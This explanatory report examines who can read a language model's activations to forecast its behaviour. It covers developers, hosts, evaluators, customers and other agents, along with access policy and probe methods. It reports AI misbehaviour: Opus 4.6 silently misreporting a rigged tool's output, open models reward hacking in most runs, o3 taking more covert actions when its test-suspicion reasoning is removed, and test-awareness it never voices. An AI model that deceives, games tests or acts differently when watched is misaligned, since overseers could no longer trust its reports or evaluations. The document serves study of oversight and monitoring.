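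In one case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces influence inside the model supported this. Someone with access to the activations could therefore have predicted the answer before the tool ran, but they could have got the same answer from a calculator. A warning that the model was going to misreport the tool's result would have been more useful, but the readings contained no sign of this in advance. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer.

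Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the readings referred to that language well before the model began writing in it. The researchers had chosen transcripts in which the switch occurred, so the result doesn't show how often the readings refer to another language when no switch follows.

The readings have also revealed signs that a model suspects it is in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and below 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a transcript if the reading of any of 50 sampled tokens refers to a test, so a false-alarm rate of 0.35% per token would be enough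 to produce the 16%. False alarms are unlikely to explain every case, given the low rate in real conversations, unless text that resembles a test causes more of them. Researchers cannot directly check what the model suspected.

These readings are a weaker basis for forecasts than a tested probe. They often contain invented details, and generating each one takes hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings reveal known facts about the input or the model's behaviour, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the same tests.

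### Cloud hosts and users of open-weight models

A company that serves a model from its own computers has the weights and each customer's full prompt in memory, so it can read the hidden states while the model runs. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that applies a trained probe to these states during live use.

For a closed model, the host's contract with the developer may forbid reading the activations, and hardware can prevent it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so the machine's owner can't inspect it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, calls for developers to protect unreleased weights this way where appropriate.

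Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and read its activations, just as a host can. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one good graphics card. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. People without such hardware can use remote services. *Undercurrent* mentions NNsight, a programming tool that can run a researcher's code on remote models through a service called NDIF. Anthropic has released trained versions of its text-reading system for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration.

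Outside companies already use this access. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting models, has built working probes for large models that it did not develop. The probes detect reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the benchmark and on which of three strong open-weight models was used. That count includes runs in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory. Goodfire used a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the hidden states that accompanies reward hacking. It says its probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed. The probes detect reward hacking during a run and do not predict it from the prompt.

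### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Evaluators of a closed model can read only what its developer lets them. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, for example (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour).

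Even access to token probabilities would help evaluators measure rare outcomes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators can use these probabilities to estimate performance directly instead of sampling many outputs. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with a particular token. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 sampled replies will start with that token, but a single pass over the prompt gives its probability.

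*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: evaluators see how the system behaves in practice, the same methods work for any model, and the developer faces less risk of leaks. The paper does not settle when an audit needs more access. For forecasting, its case is strong when evaluators can run the exact prompt they care about, because they can then observe the behaviour directly.

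The case is weaker if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A forecast based on the original test runs would have underestimated how often o3 acts covertly when it doesn't suspect a test. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

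Getting a useful result depends on the method of reading activations as well as on having access to them. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used text readings of the model's activations, and in less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools.

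Evaluators have mostly had black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But a body that receives a model for testing doesn't necessarily get access to its activations. Britain's testing system is voluntary, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister has not ruled out legislation.

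In May 2026, Apollo Research called for developers to give evaluators access to activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognizes a test without saying so. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own teams. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment supports its concern about test results.

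The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to requiring access to activations. Under the code, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations, token scores and chains of thought "as appropriate". A separate provision extends adequate access to independent evaluators, who must agree to protect confidential information. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

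The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. Charnock and colleagues think the word "appropriate" could mean black-box, grey-box or white-box access, depending on whether the standard is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If they're right, a developer could sometimes comply without sharing any activations.

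Developers worry that deeper access could help someone steal or copy a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run their own code on the developer's servers, where they can study the activations but can't copy the weights. A linear probe would suit this arrangement well, because the evaluator could supply labelled prompts, have the probe trained on those servers and receive only one score for each new prompt. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared definitions of the access levels, so that developers and evaluators know what to expect.

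### Customers and other AI agents

A customer who uses a closed model over the internet gets its text and perhaps the probabilities of a few tokens. A complete set of token scores would reveal much more. With $h$ as the last layer's hidden state after a final rescaling and $W$ as the unembedding matrix, the scores are

$$z = Wh$$

There are usually far more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in $h$, so the scores generally contain all the information in $h$. For any linear probe $w \cdot h$ there is then a set of weights $u$ for which

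$$u \cdot z = w \cdot h$$

A customer wouldn't need to know $W$, because they could train a probe directly on the scores. This probe would read only the last layer, which was the best one for Kazei's refusal probe but not for the correctness probe. Full scores would also help competitors, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. The 20 most likely tokens that Kainan and Zychlinski had for GPT-4o and Gemini contain much less information, though they may be enough to show whether a reply will open like a refusal.

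Customers can also use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. Ashuach and colleagues found that cross-model probes lost little accuracy on ordinary test sets, but they tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions. A leading closed model may have much less in common with its stand-in. If the closed model gets 95% of the questions right and the open one 60%, their results can match on at most 65%. The probe could still learn which questions are hard, but the open model's own success would be a less reliable predictor of the closed model's. Stand-ins are probably less useful for predicting refusals, because developers set different policies and Mishra and colleagues found that part of the refusal signal is specific to each model.

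An AI agent usually has no more access to another model's activations than a customer does. An agent that negotiates with another company's model sees that model's messages and anything its own operator can look up. Using the same model as the other agent doesn't help much, because each agent's hidden states depend on its own prompt, including any private instructions from its operator.

Two operators who wanted their agents to trust each other could reveal their weights and prompts, or have a third party run an agreed probe on both. Charnock and colleagues mention two techniques that could allow this without revealing secrets: secure enclaves, which keep data private while a computer processes it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. Both probably need to become more efficient before people can rely on them for computations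 as large as a language model's.

### The exact model and the full prompt

Someone with their own copy of an open-weight model still needs the whole prompt to forecast what another operator's copy will do. Operators often add instructions that users can't see, and these can change both the model's activations and its response, so a forecast made without them may not apply. For example, two models refused less often when Goel and colleagues added a clinical response protocol to the prompt.

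An agent's prompt also grows during the task. Each tool result changes the text the next decision depends on, so an earlier forecast can't reflect it. Anyone using a probe on an agent therefore has to rerun it at each decision, with the latest results included.

The model's weights also have to match those of the version the probe was trained on. A developer may fine-tune a model without changing its name, and a probe that worked on the old version may give wrong scores on the new one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version.

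*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) offers a partial solution. It fits small adapters that translate the hidden states of different models into a shared format. Probes trained in this format on several other models worked unchanged on OLMo, an open model, and classified examples almost as well as probes fitted to OLMo's own hidden states. After an update, a developer might therefore need only a new adapter, not new training labels. The developer would still need some fresh labels to check the probe, because the update may have changed the behaviour that the probe forecasts. For example, if the new version answers questions that the old one refused, the forecasts could be wrong even with a perfect adapter.

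### Acting on a forecast before the model chooses

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever is in the closed box, but if the predictor is reliable, people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer.

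The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for this to happen. Let $p_1$ be the chance that it forecasts "one box" for people who take one box, and $p_2$ the chance that it does so for people who take both. Those who take one box receive more on average if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,p_2 + 1{,}000$$

or $p_1 - p_2 > 0.001$. The forecasts do have to vary with the choices, though. For a predictor that always forecasts "one box", $p_1 - p_2$ is zero, however often it is right.

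Forecasts from a language model's activations at the last prompt token can differ between prompts or models, but they can't predict which choice the model will make in a given run when its choices vary between runs of the same prompt.

To predict a model's choice, someone needs its activations early enough to act on them. Developers and hosts can pause a model after it has read the prompt, act on the forecast and then let it continue. Gemini's misuse probes are already used at this point, although they don't forecast choices. If a model's weights are open, someone can run a private copy on another operator's prompt before that operator's copy makes its choice.

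| Party | What it can usually read | Can it forecast a choice from the model's activations and act first? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations and full prompts | Yes, while the model is in use |
| Cloud host | The same for models on its servers, unless hardware or a contract prevents it | Yes, while the model is in use |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Weights and activations, but other operators' prompts only if they share them | Yes, if they have the exact weights and prompt |
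| Outside evaluator or government institute | Outputs, sometimes reasoning, and activations only by agreement | Only in tests for which the developer grants access to activations |
| Customer of a closed model | Text and perhaps a few token probabilities | No, only from past behaviour, including trial runs |
| Another AI agent | Messages and whatever its operator can read | Usually not, only from past behaviour |

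The time available also depends on when the model settles on its choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues could forecast most tool calls before the first reasoning token, so a developer would have the whole of the reasoning in which to act. In Mendi and Bent's experiment on whether an assistant would speak or stay silent, forecasts became reliable only at the end of the reasoning. By then the model is about to act, which leaves time for an automatic response but not for a person to decide.
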